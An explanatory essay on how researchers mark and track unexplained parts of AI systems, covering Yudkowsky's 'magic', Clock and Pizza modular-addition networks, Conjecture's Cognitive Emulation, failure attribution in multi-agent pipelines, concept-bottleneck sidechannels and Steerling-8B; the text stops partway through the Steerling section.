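# Marking and tracking unexplained components in AI systems

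## What it means to mark a component as unexplained

People usually explain an AI system by splitting it into parts, saying what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce some behaviour, such as answering a question or refusing a request. The split almost never covers the whole system, and whatever it leaves out is the remainder. An unexplained component is a part of the system that affects behaviour although nobody can say how. The problem is worst in neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain these networks from the inside. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as reverse engineering what networks have learned into algorithms and concepts that humans can understand. Marking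 an unexplained component means recording it in the explanation, so that readers can see where the explanation stops.

A simple version of the practice comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI. In *Say Not “Complexity”* he recalls asking Marcello, a young math olympiad competitor, how an AI might work out how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello replied that the AI would need "complexity" to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky objected that the word did not narrow down what would actually happen. During the year they then worked together, they said "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y". Because "magic" is obviously not an explanation, it served as a reminder of work still to do, whereas "complexity" would have felt like an answer.

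Yudkowsky has the same complaint about "emergence". In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he accepts the verb, as in chemistry emerging from interactions between atoms, where a detailed physical theory describes how. He rejects the noun as an explanation in its own right. His test is to delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the sentence now predicts anything different. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* applies the test to "quicksort is a recursive algorithm", a sentence about a standard method for sorting lists. Deleting "recursive" loses information, and the reply argues that deleting "emergent" does too. That seems right up to a point, since calling intelligence emergent at least rules out a single clever neuron. But "emergent" doesn't describe any step in the process, as "recursive" does by indicating that the procedure calls itself on smaller lists.

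Yudkowsky admits that marking a component as "magic" has drawbacks. People get more credit for a model that seems finished than for one with a marked gap, and sometimes the parts that were not magic turn out not to matter either. Conjecture, an AI company, has since proposed tracking "Magic" through whole AI systems.

### Sketches and filler terms

Philosophers of science drew a similar distinction when studying biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. If A→B→C stands for a mechanism, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify is a gap in the explanation. A description with such gaps is a "mechanism sketch". It becomes a "mechanism schema" once scientists can fill it in with known parts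 and activities.

Gaps in a sketch are easy to hide. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver lists "filler terms" such as "activate", "inhibit", "process", "encode" and "represent", which indicate that something happens at a step without detailing what. Craver accepts a filler term if everyone acknowledges it as a placeholder, or if a scientist could replace it with a well-understood mechanism on request. Filler terms become harmful when people forget that they are provisional, because people then have only an illusion of understanding.

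Interpretability researchers routinely use the words "encode" and "represent", so the warning applies directly to their work. Suppose a researcher finds a unit inside a network that becomes active on sarcastic text and reports that it "represents sarcasm". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would separate the vehicle, the piece of the network doing the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. The label gives the content, but how the network computes the unit's value and what later parts do with it may both still be unexplained.

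Machamer and colleagues' detailed history of protein synthesis includes gaps that nobody could see by looking at the diagrams. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It showed the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and the site where the cell assembles them, but it had no step that put the amino acids in the right order, and no box or question mark to show that a step was missing. Zamecnik recalled decades later that his group knew DNA had to be involved somewhere, though the diagram didn't show it. In 1954 James Watson filled the gap by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. The proposal was plausible but wrong, and most of the cell's RNA turned out to be too similar from species to species to supply the different holes that different proteins would need. The order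 actually comes from messenger RNA, whose bases pair with matching bases on the smaller RNAs that deliver the amino acids.

A question mark on Zamecnik's diagram would have marked the gap without losing any of the science. Watson's diagram was harder to fix this way, because a false step looks just like a true one until there is evidence against it.

"Marked" and "unmarked" describe the explanation, not the system. The same component can be marked in one diagram and missing from another. To mark a component is to include it in the explanation and state that nobody knows what happens there. Without a mark, the gap is hidden by a filler term, wording that skips the missing step, or a mistaken story. Marking a component does not explain it, but it gives researchers something to measure and test. In interpretability, the usual mark is the error term, the part of a network's internal numbers that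 a reconstruction from understood pieces fails to reproduce.

### The parts of a network

When a language model reads "The opposite of hot is", it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In this example there are five vectors, one for each word, and they pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

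A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between columns, so the column for "is" can use information from the column for "hot". The MLP works on one column at a time, mixing its numbers and applying a simple non-linear rule, such as setting every negative value to zero. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. After the final layer, the model converts the last column into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The token with the highest logit is the most probable, here presumably "cold".

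Single neurons are often hard to use as units of explanation because they don't have a clear meaning. Williams and colleagues recount that early work on image networks suggested individual neurons stood for things like *red* or *vertical edge*, but this match came into question as models grew. Many researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit that detects that direction, which researchers treat as one interpretable building block. In the example, one feature might grow strong whenever the text is about temperature.

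Two procedures connect such parts to behaviour. Ablation replaces a component's value with zero, with an average, or with its value from another input, and the researcher then watches what changes. Attribution divides up credit for an output among the components. The running total makes a basic version easy. If the final column is a sum of contributions, *x* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, and the model gets the logit for "cold" by multiplying that column with a fixed vector *u*, then (leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output)

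logit = *u*·*x* = *u*·*x*₁ + … + *u*·*x*ₙ

and each term is one component's direct contribution. Say the logit is 10 and a component that nobody can interpret supplies 3 of it. Then 30 percent of the direct contribution is unexplained. Ablating that component could lower the logit by more than 3 or by less, because later layers also respond to what it wrote into the column.

### Whether networks are already understood

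Some researchers deny that AI systems have unexplained components to mark. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to call a neural network a black box. They reason that people designed and built these systems, and so know their mechanistic structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are trained to approximate. Unpredictable behaviour does not change this, in their view, because every computational system, including pendulums and databases, sometimes behaves in ways that its experts cannot predict. The researchers also suspect that talk of mystery mostly helps to sell AI.

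Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, also lists the mathematics of the network, the training procedure and the training objective as known, but not the result of training. The designers write down a problem, and the training procedure searches for numbers that solve it. Nobody chooses the solution or can work it out by reading the training code.

The dispute would be hard to settle if the objective and the architecture fixed the algorithm, and there is a small, clean experiment showing that they don't. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. (They used 59 positions where a clock has 12.) The networks learned to place the numbers around circles. After that, some of them used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. Others used the Pizza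 algorithm, which averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 on a clock face lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that gives 14, which is 2. The two methods produce different logits for a candidate answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets how far round the circle one step goes. Both formulas peak at the correct answer. The extra factor in Pizza shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. For 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and the method cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

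Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the random starting numbers could switch the algorithm, and that many networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. No designer put those copies there, although a defender of Guest and colleagues might point out that people did choose the difference in attention between the two main networks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. The networks use a looser version, in which each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and combining neurons with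 different frequencies singles it out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with and without attention, and with one layer or several. So whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the comparison is.

Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in every field "bottom out", or stop, at some level, and that this level depends on what its researchers want to know. Anyone who calls a component unexplained should therefore say what kind of explanation is missing. Guest and colleagues can reasonably say that someone whose explanations stop at matrices and training objectives has nothing left to explain about a neural network. But someone who needs to know which sums a network will get wrong needs its algorithm, and knowing how people built the network does not supply that. Researchers had to study trained networks to find even the shared template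 that McCracken and colleagues describe.

It is unclear whether a full explanation always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. But Gyges suspects that for some highly optimised systems no explanation will be shorter than the system itself, in which case some components will remain marked as unexplained permanently.

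### Three questions about an unexplained part

Once a component carries a mark, there are three things to ask about it:

1. Where does it sit?
2. How much of the behaviour passes through it?
3. What could it do on other inputs?

People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, an analyst might find the circles in one of the addition networks, get no further, and write "magic" over everything between the circles and the logits. The marked region's location is exact, and its share is total because every answer passes through it. But the analyst knows nothing about inputs other than the sums already tried.

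The share of a network's behavior that a formula explains can mislead, even when it is measured carefully. Zhong and colleagues took a network that used the Pizza algorithm, cut its input down to a single circle, and checked how well each formula fitted its logits. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance. The formula for Clock, the wrong algorithm, still accounted for about 75 percent. An analyst who knew only about Clock could have reported that the network was three-quarters explained and attributed the rest to noise. But most of the missing quarter came from the factor that makes Pizza fail on opposite numbers, which is what an analyst would most want to know about the network.

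The hardest of the three questions to answer is what a component could do on other inputs, and Craver's account of explanation shows why. Craver, borrowing from the philosopher James Woodward, holds that an explanation lets people say how a system would behave if conditions were different, which a model that merely fits the data may not do. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a squid's nerve fibre, which people could use to derive the electrical behaviour of many kinds of neuron in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley nonetheless insisted that they had not explained the signal, because the equations described little of the underlying mechanism.

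The addition networks show how a narrow test can miss what a component does. Reduced to one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 percent of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4 percent. The circles compensate where others fail, so a test that used only numbers close together on the first circle could make the other two look almost idle.

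## Locating opaque parts in systems built from modules

Zhong and colleagues had to search for the parts of their addition networks because training had produced each network as one block of numbers. Many AI products are easier to divide into parts because programmers assemble them from modules, such as a search tool, a language model and ordinary code, and know where each module begins and ends. If only one module is opaque, they can at least say which one.

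### Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, proposed building powerful AI this way. Its proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, describes systems that copy the steps of human reasoning without having to simulate a brain. A chess system, for example, would play well for the same reasons that people do. Each step can run on ordinary code or on a neural network, as long as it does what the human step would do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

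Leahy and Alfour's proposal uses "Magic" much as Yudkowsky used the word with Marcello, for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, as does a lot of human intuition. Leahy and Alfour accept that useful systems will need some of it. They ask developers to build systems from simpler parts, to use uninterpretable methods as rarely as possible, and to record where they use them and why. They hoped developers could then predict what a system could do and keep it within roughly human abilities.

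A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) promised more. Developers would use language models sparingly, keep a human in the loop, and have "guarantees about what the system will do, why it will do it".

It isn't obvious how to count uses of Magic. A program that calls a huge language model once has fewer marked places than one with ten small image classifiers, but it probably contains far more computation that nobody understands.

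### The comparison with Rust

A footnote to the proposal compares the tracking of Magic with a feature of the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that might misuse memory. The compiler can't check some useful operations, so programmers must put these in blocks labeled `unsafe`. Conjecture wanted similar labels in AI systems, so that "you can always know where the Magic is happening".

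Searching a Rust program and its libraries for the keyword `unsafe` finds every place where a programmer has taken over responsibility for memory safety from the compiler. An `unsafe` block is sound if ordinary Rust code cannot cause a memory error by using it, whatever values that code passes in. If all of these blocks are sound, code outside them cannot corrupt memory. The compiler does not check soundness, so the programmer who writes the block has to establish it, ideally with a proof.

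The guarantee covers memory errors and a few related faults, so a program with no unsafe blocks can still calculate a tax bill incorrectly. A faulty unsafe block can also cause a crash in unlabelled code. For example, an unsafe block might record that a list has ten entries when the program has reserved memory for only eight. When ordinary code later asks for the ninth entry, the request passes the check against the recorded length, and the program reads memory that belongs to something else. Mistakes in neighbouring code can also make an unsafe block unsound if the block relies on a stored length that the neighbouring code can change.

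Much of this also applies to neural modules. Developers can label every call to a language model and search for the labels, although an ordinary compiler won't stop someone from adding an unlabelled call. A bad answer from the model can cause errors much later in the program, and a bug in earlier code can produce a prompt that nobody planned for.

Soundness in Rust has no counterpart for large language models. A Rust programmer can write a short block of code and prove that no input makes it corrupt memory. Nobody can prove that a large language model will answer correctly on every input, and for most tasks nobody could even state precisely what such a proof would have to establish. Ordinary code around the model can enforce weaker guarantees. For example, a few lines can reject any output that isn't a number between 0 and 100, whatever the input, but they won't catch an output of 40 when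 the right answer is 60.

### Objections, and what Conjecture built

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, mostly wanted to know how any of this would work. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, by the users Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, called the passage on minimising Magic "where the juice is" and said Conjecture had hardly explained it. The post also asked whether understanding a system today would help anyone forecast its abilities later. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what that person will be able to do at thirty. This worry applies most directly to systems that keep learning. A fixed pipeline doesn't, but its users will still give it inputs that nobody has tried.

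Conjecture replied that it planned a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked whether it was still coming.

Others doubted that a cap at human level would make a system safe. *A couple of questions about Conjecture’s Cognitive Emulation* points out that a module with human abilities might write in seconds what takes a person hours. Institutions depend, in ways nobody has fully worked out, on people being slow, such as in the time they need to coordinate. Fast modules could therefore disrupt institutions even if each reasoned exactly as a person does.

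*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* compares CoEm to AutoGPT, a program that chains calls to a language model. It argues that such systems may look harmless now but offer a ready-made way to multiply the abilities of a stronger model later. This objection seems to me the hardest to answer by marking alone.

 

If a developer replaces a model with a stronger one in the same slot, the map of modules doesn't change and still shows one marked place. Conjecture had also withheld technical details because competitors were racing to build powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would then have to take any safety properties at face value, as they do with black boxes. According to the post, Leahy acknowledged the difficulties in an interview.

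By the end of 2024, Conjecture had some working tools. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) describe Tactics, a platform for running programs that consult language models, and CTAC, a programming language designed around such calls. Their sample program marks its model call with a `$do` instruction, so a reader can see where the model is used. This kind of visible marking is one of the functions of `unsafe` in Rust. They called CTAC an early proof of concept. They made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases and listed "formal guarantees" among the things that a future training method might make possible. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was shutting down.

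The roadmap's most useful example is Voyager, another group's system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. GPT-4 acted in the game only by writing small programs, which people could read and later programs could reuse. Some were sensible, such as `craftChest.js`, though Leahy and Alfour are less impressed by `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. The opaque part of Voyager is the process by which GPT-4 writes the programs. The finished programs are ordinary code, so a Rust-style proof about them is at least possible.

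### A pipeline with one opaque module

Suppose a shop handles refund requests with four modules:

1. A parser extracts the order number from the customer's email.
2. A database lookup returns the order: boots, £80, delivered on 3 March, returnable within 30 days.
3. A language model receives the email, the order and today's date, 20 April, and writes a decision.
4. A rule-based check blocks any refund larger than the price.

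The model approves an £80 refund 48 days after delivery, which is past the limit. An engineer opens the log, which records each module's input and output. The parser extracted the right number and the lookup returned the right order, so the model received both dates and the limit but still gave the wrong output. The check compared only the amounts, which were both £80. It had no rule about dates, so it let the refund through.

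The engineer knows which module was opaque, what it received and what it produced, and can explain the other three by reading their code. But the engineer can't tell from the log why the model approved the refund. The model may have miscounted the days, or given the customer's story about a hospital stay more weight than the limit. The engineer can delete the story and run the model again, preferably several times, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the refunds stop, the story mattered for this email, but the engineer still doesn't know how it mattered or whether a story about a sick dog would work as well.

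Adding a date rule to the check would block late refunds regardless of what the model wrote. The shop could then rely on the check without understanding the model any better, but only for mistakes that someone has written a rule for.

### When modules influence each other

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon, describes when people can study a system one part at a time. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it responds only to the others' aggregate behaviour. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so someone predicting temperatures over the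 next few minutes can consider each room separately.

The refund pipeline comes close to this. Each module runs once and passes on a small output. If the lookup causes 2 percent of requests to fail and the model causes a separate 5 percent to fail, repairing the lookup should cut failures from 7 percent to 5. Failures can be attributed to individual modules when repairing one module doesn't change the mistakes the others make.

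Repairing one module at a time to see whether results improve stops working as a way to locate faults if the modules have adapted to each other. For example, a parser in a refund system might swap the day and month when it extracts dates. The team, unaware of the bug, adjusts the model's instructions until the answers come out right. When someone later repairs the parser, refund decisions get worse because the instructions still compensate for the swapped dates.

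Feedback causes a different problem. If the check returns rejected decisions to the model with reasons, and the model tries again, each new attempt depends on those reasons as well as on the customer's email. A bad refund may get through only because the model made an error and the check had a gap. Fixing either would have prevented the failure, so the failure could be attributed entirely to either one.

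### Blaming an agent or a step

This mutual influence is extensive in multi-agent systems, where several language models work on a task by exchanging messages, because each message can become part of the input to every later turn. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure anyway. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and people designed one, the five-agent Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

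The benchmark's definition of blame is counterfactual. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace agent *i*'s mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, adjust the later actions accordingly, and call the new run *τ*′. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is blamed, which settles cases of joint responsibility by convention. There is also a problem with adjusting the later actions: if the adjustment makes all of them correct, then repairing the very first mistake will rescue almost any run, even if that mistake was harmless. The experts must have relied partly on their own sense of which mistakes were serious.

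Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. On Magentic-One's logs, the best method identified the right step 8.77 percent of the time.

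Agent accuracy is the less strict measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may have many turns in one log, and a method still gets credit if it picks the wrong turn by the right agent.

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the inputs it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with full inputs, tool records and a way to run each system again. They used an agent that could search the records for itself, and removed information to see what it needed:

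| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with re-runs | 67% | 33% |

The inputs matter more for finding the step than for finding the agent. This fits the refund example, where the engineer could blame the model only after seeing that its input was right. Being able to rerun the system helped surprisingly little. These figures also assume that the method has the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the method using the full record found the right agent 59 percent of the time and the right step 26 percent of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs its experiments without the answer by default, since people debugging a real system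 often don't have one.

Who&When and TraceElephant use different tasks and different rules for assigning blame, so the rise from 14 percent in the first to 30 percent in the second shouldn't be read as progress on one problem. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues excuse an early mistake if a later agent had the job of catching it. In the refund pipeline, the model is at fault under Who&When's rule, but the check would be at fault under TraceElephant's if its job included checking dates. Both verdicts are compatible with the same log, and neither shows what happened inside the model. Even with the rule fixed, Chen and colleagues' annotators often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

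A benchmark can also allow for more than one cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models name the steps that led to a failure, give reasons, and propose what the agent should have done. GPT-5.1 then scores the reasoning from 1 to 10, partly on how well it agrees with human judgments. This method is better suited to failures with joint causes, but a high score still shows only that the model's account of the messages is convincing.

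The accuracy figures will probably soon be out of date. Chen and colleagues compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the error-propagation study still used GPT-4o in October 2026, when much stronger models were available.

### What the text between modules leaves out

If two agents in a multi-agent system communicate only through text, the log is a complete record of what one passed to the other, but it contains much less information about how the first agent arrived at what it wrote. A language model computes through all its layers for every token, and only the chosen token reaches the log. For example, a model asked to take a 15 percent restocking fee off £80 may write "£68" with no working, and an engineer can't tell from the log how it got that answer.

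Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This puts more of the reasoning into the log, but perhaps not all of it. If the shop switched to a more capable model, that model might do more of the reasoning behind each refund between the written steps.

The shop could give the engineer more to read by requiring the model to state its reasons, but the decision might not depend on them. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, is designed to route a network's decision through named concepts. To test a stated reason, the engineer could change "within 30 days" to "outside 30 days" in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If it still approves the refund, the decision probably didn't depend on that line.

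## Networks designed with a separate uninterpreted channel

The engineer in the refund example had to edit the model's written reasoning to find out whether the decision depended on it. The design of a concept bottleneck model settles part of that question in advance. The network first estimates a value for each concept on a list that people have chosen and named, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts an answer, such as "cat", from those values alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Training data is expensive because it must include the right value for every concept as well as the right answer, but anyone can then read the concepts behind a prediction. A user can also correct a wrong concept and rerun the last step, which researchers call an intervention.

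Accuracy suffers when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing classifier with the concept "Tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so this concept alone cannot distinguish them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using only 9 of the 85 available concepts. A bottleneck model identified 68.2 percent of the animals, and an ordinary network 92.5 percent. Better concept detection would have closed only part of the gap, because a simple linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts got only 76.2 percent right.

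Designers could add more concepts, but someone has to think of them and label them, so they usually add an uninterpreted channel instead, known in the literature as a sidechannel or residual. It carries extra numbers from the input to the last step, bypassing the concepts. These numbers have no assigned meaning. They usually restore the lost accuracy, but the network may then rely mostly on the channel and hardly use the concepts.

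Some networks develop a hidden channel that nobody added. Concept values are often numbers between 0 and 1, and a network might learn to give "whiskers" a value of 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for tigers. A person reads both as "yes", while the last step can use the second decimal place to separate cats from tigers. This is concept leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible use of the true concepts:

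leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 76 percent accuracy and a pure bottleneck model reaches 85 percent, 9 points come from leakage. This subtraction doesn't work for models with a deliberate uninterpreted channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit. Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. A user who corrects a concept's value from 0.97 to 1 erases the extra information encoded in the decimals along with the error, and the answer can get worse. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the last step removes the decimals, though the last step may still use irrelevant concepts.

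### How much a prediction depends on the channel

To measure how heavily a network relies on its channel, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, first describe all such networks with one formula. A network computes concepts *c* and channel values *z* from an input *x*, and an answer *y* from both:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*x*) · *p*(*z*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*c*, *z*)

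The sum runs over all possible values of *c* and *z*. Debot and Marra then replace *p*(*z*|*x*) with *p*(*z*), which is the same for every input. If the channel carries a vector, for instance, they can use its average over the training data. The concepts are now the only route from the input to the answer. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the fraction of inputs for which the prediction stays the same after this change. A score of 60 percent means that cutting the channel off from the input changed 40 percent of the answers. (One sentence in the paper describes the score the other way round, as how often predictions change, but the formula and the results count agreement.)

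The paper also gets a confidence interval wrong. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to put the 95 percent interval for a score of 60 percent, measured on 1,000 examples, at 58 to 62 percent. Under that inequality, the chance of an error of *ε* or more is at most 2*e*^(−2*Nε*²) for *N* examples. Setting this bound equal to 0.05 with *N* = 1,000 gives *ε* ≈ 0.043, so the interval should run from 55.7 to 64.3 percent. An interval of ±2 points would take about 4,600 examples.

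SIS is easy to understand, but it measures only changes in the final answer. A channel that raises the model's confidence in an answer from 60 to 99 percent does not change the score. If almost every image has the same correct answer, the two versions will mostly agree whatever the channel does. An average vector may also be unlike any input the last step received in training, in which case some of the answers change because the input is unusual. Debot and Marra avoid part of this problem in some of their models by learning the constant during training.

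### Using a channel without needing it

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two image datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair. The networks had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive. The remaining attributes served as concepts, but they don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the networks had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits, which determine the sum.

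Debot and Marra first trained networks only for accuracy, and these relied heavily on the channel in both tasks. Even the MNIST-Addition networks whose last step was flexible enough to do the addition from the concepts did so. Ordinary training doesn't penalise use of the channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without a working channel. With this penalty, the flexible networks on MNIST-Addition reached high accuracy while barely using the channel.

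The penalty also reduced accuracy only slightly on CelebA, at least for a network with a linear last step, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The most accurate version without the penalty scored 84.94 percent, and the most accurate version with it scored 84.75 percent. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled channel values without the penalty, but to concepts such as gray hair with it. So heavy use of a channel is weak evidence that the concepts are missing something important. Debot and Marra also tried randomly switching the channel off during training, and training the concept part to predict the answer by itself, but both methods raised SIS less than the direct penalty did.

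On MNIST-Addition, networks with simple last steps were accurate when they depended on the channel and inaccurate otherwise. Debot and Marra explain why with a smaller case, the XOR function, in which the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear last step computes *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. To get the two "yes" cases right, it needs *b* + *w*₁ > 0 and *b* + *w*₂ > 0, which add up to 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0. But the two "no" cases need *b* ≤ 0 and *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0, which add up to 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right.

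A channel solves the problem by carrying two more values, "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the last step only has to add. The channel uses only information already in the concepts, but it does a calculation that the last step can't do, in a place where nobody can read it. An older measure, the completeness score, would miss this because it only checks whether the channel contains information beyond the concepts. A network could copy its whole answer into one channel value and still get a perfect completeness score if the concepts determined that answer. A reader could then follow the last step completely without learning how the network reached its answer.

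One design with a readable last step avoided the dilemma. It applies logical rules to the concepts, and several rules together can express a function that no linear step can. Its usual training failed to find good rules, but when Debot and Marra supplied rules from decision trees, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence on MNIST-Addition.

### Corrections that reach the channel

An uninterpreted channel also interferes with interventions. Suppose a bird classifier fails to detect a red breast, and its channel carries evidence for a brown species. If a user corrects the breast colour, that evidence remains in the channel and may outweigh the correction.

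Marcou and colleagues' residual stochastic model lets the correction change the channel as well. For each image, the network estimates a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts and the channel variables, including how they vary together. When a user corrects the concepts, the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian gives new expected values for the channel:

new *μ*ᵣ = *μ*ᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (*z*꜀ − *μ*꜀)

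Here *μ*꜀ and *μ*ᵣ are the original expected values of the concepts and the channel, *z*꜀ holds the corrected concepts, and the Σ matrices hold the covariances. For example, one concept might have an expected value of −1 and a variance of 1, and one channel variable an expected value of −0.5, with a covariance of 0.6 between them. If the user moves the concept to 2, a change of 3, the channel variable rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, to 1.3. If the covariance were zero, the channel variable would stay at −0.5.

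On a dataset of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts, the model got 68.2 percent right before any corrections. A similar model without the uninterpreted channel got 49.0 percent, and an ordinary network got 64.8 percent. The first model's accuracy rose above 90 percent once Marcou and colleagues had corrected all 22 concepts.

The Gaussian doesn't fully explain this, because Marcou and colleagues also trained the model to give the right answer after corrections. When they left out that training and enlarged the channel from 20 variables to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy, even with the Gaussian still in place. With the training, corrections worked at both sizes. They also warn that a network may learn only weak covariances within a single image, so that a correction barely changes the channel's values. Even when those values do change, nobody knows what the variables mean.

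### Steerling-8B

These image classifiers choose from a short list of answers using at most a few hundred concepts. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that applies the same idea to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts from blank positions and fills them in, whereas most language models write one token after another. Its layers otherwise work much like those of other language models and end in a final vector *h* at each position.

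Steerling splits the final vector into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into named concepts, and trained a classifier to label the rest of the training text. The second part, *u*, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The remainder, *ε*, is *h* − *k* − *u*. It resembles the error terms left over when researchers fit a dictionary of features to a finished network, except that Steerling was designed to include it.

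The logit for a token *y* splits in the same way, with *w* as the model's fixed vector for that token:

logit(*y*) = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *ε*·*w*

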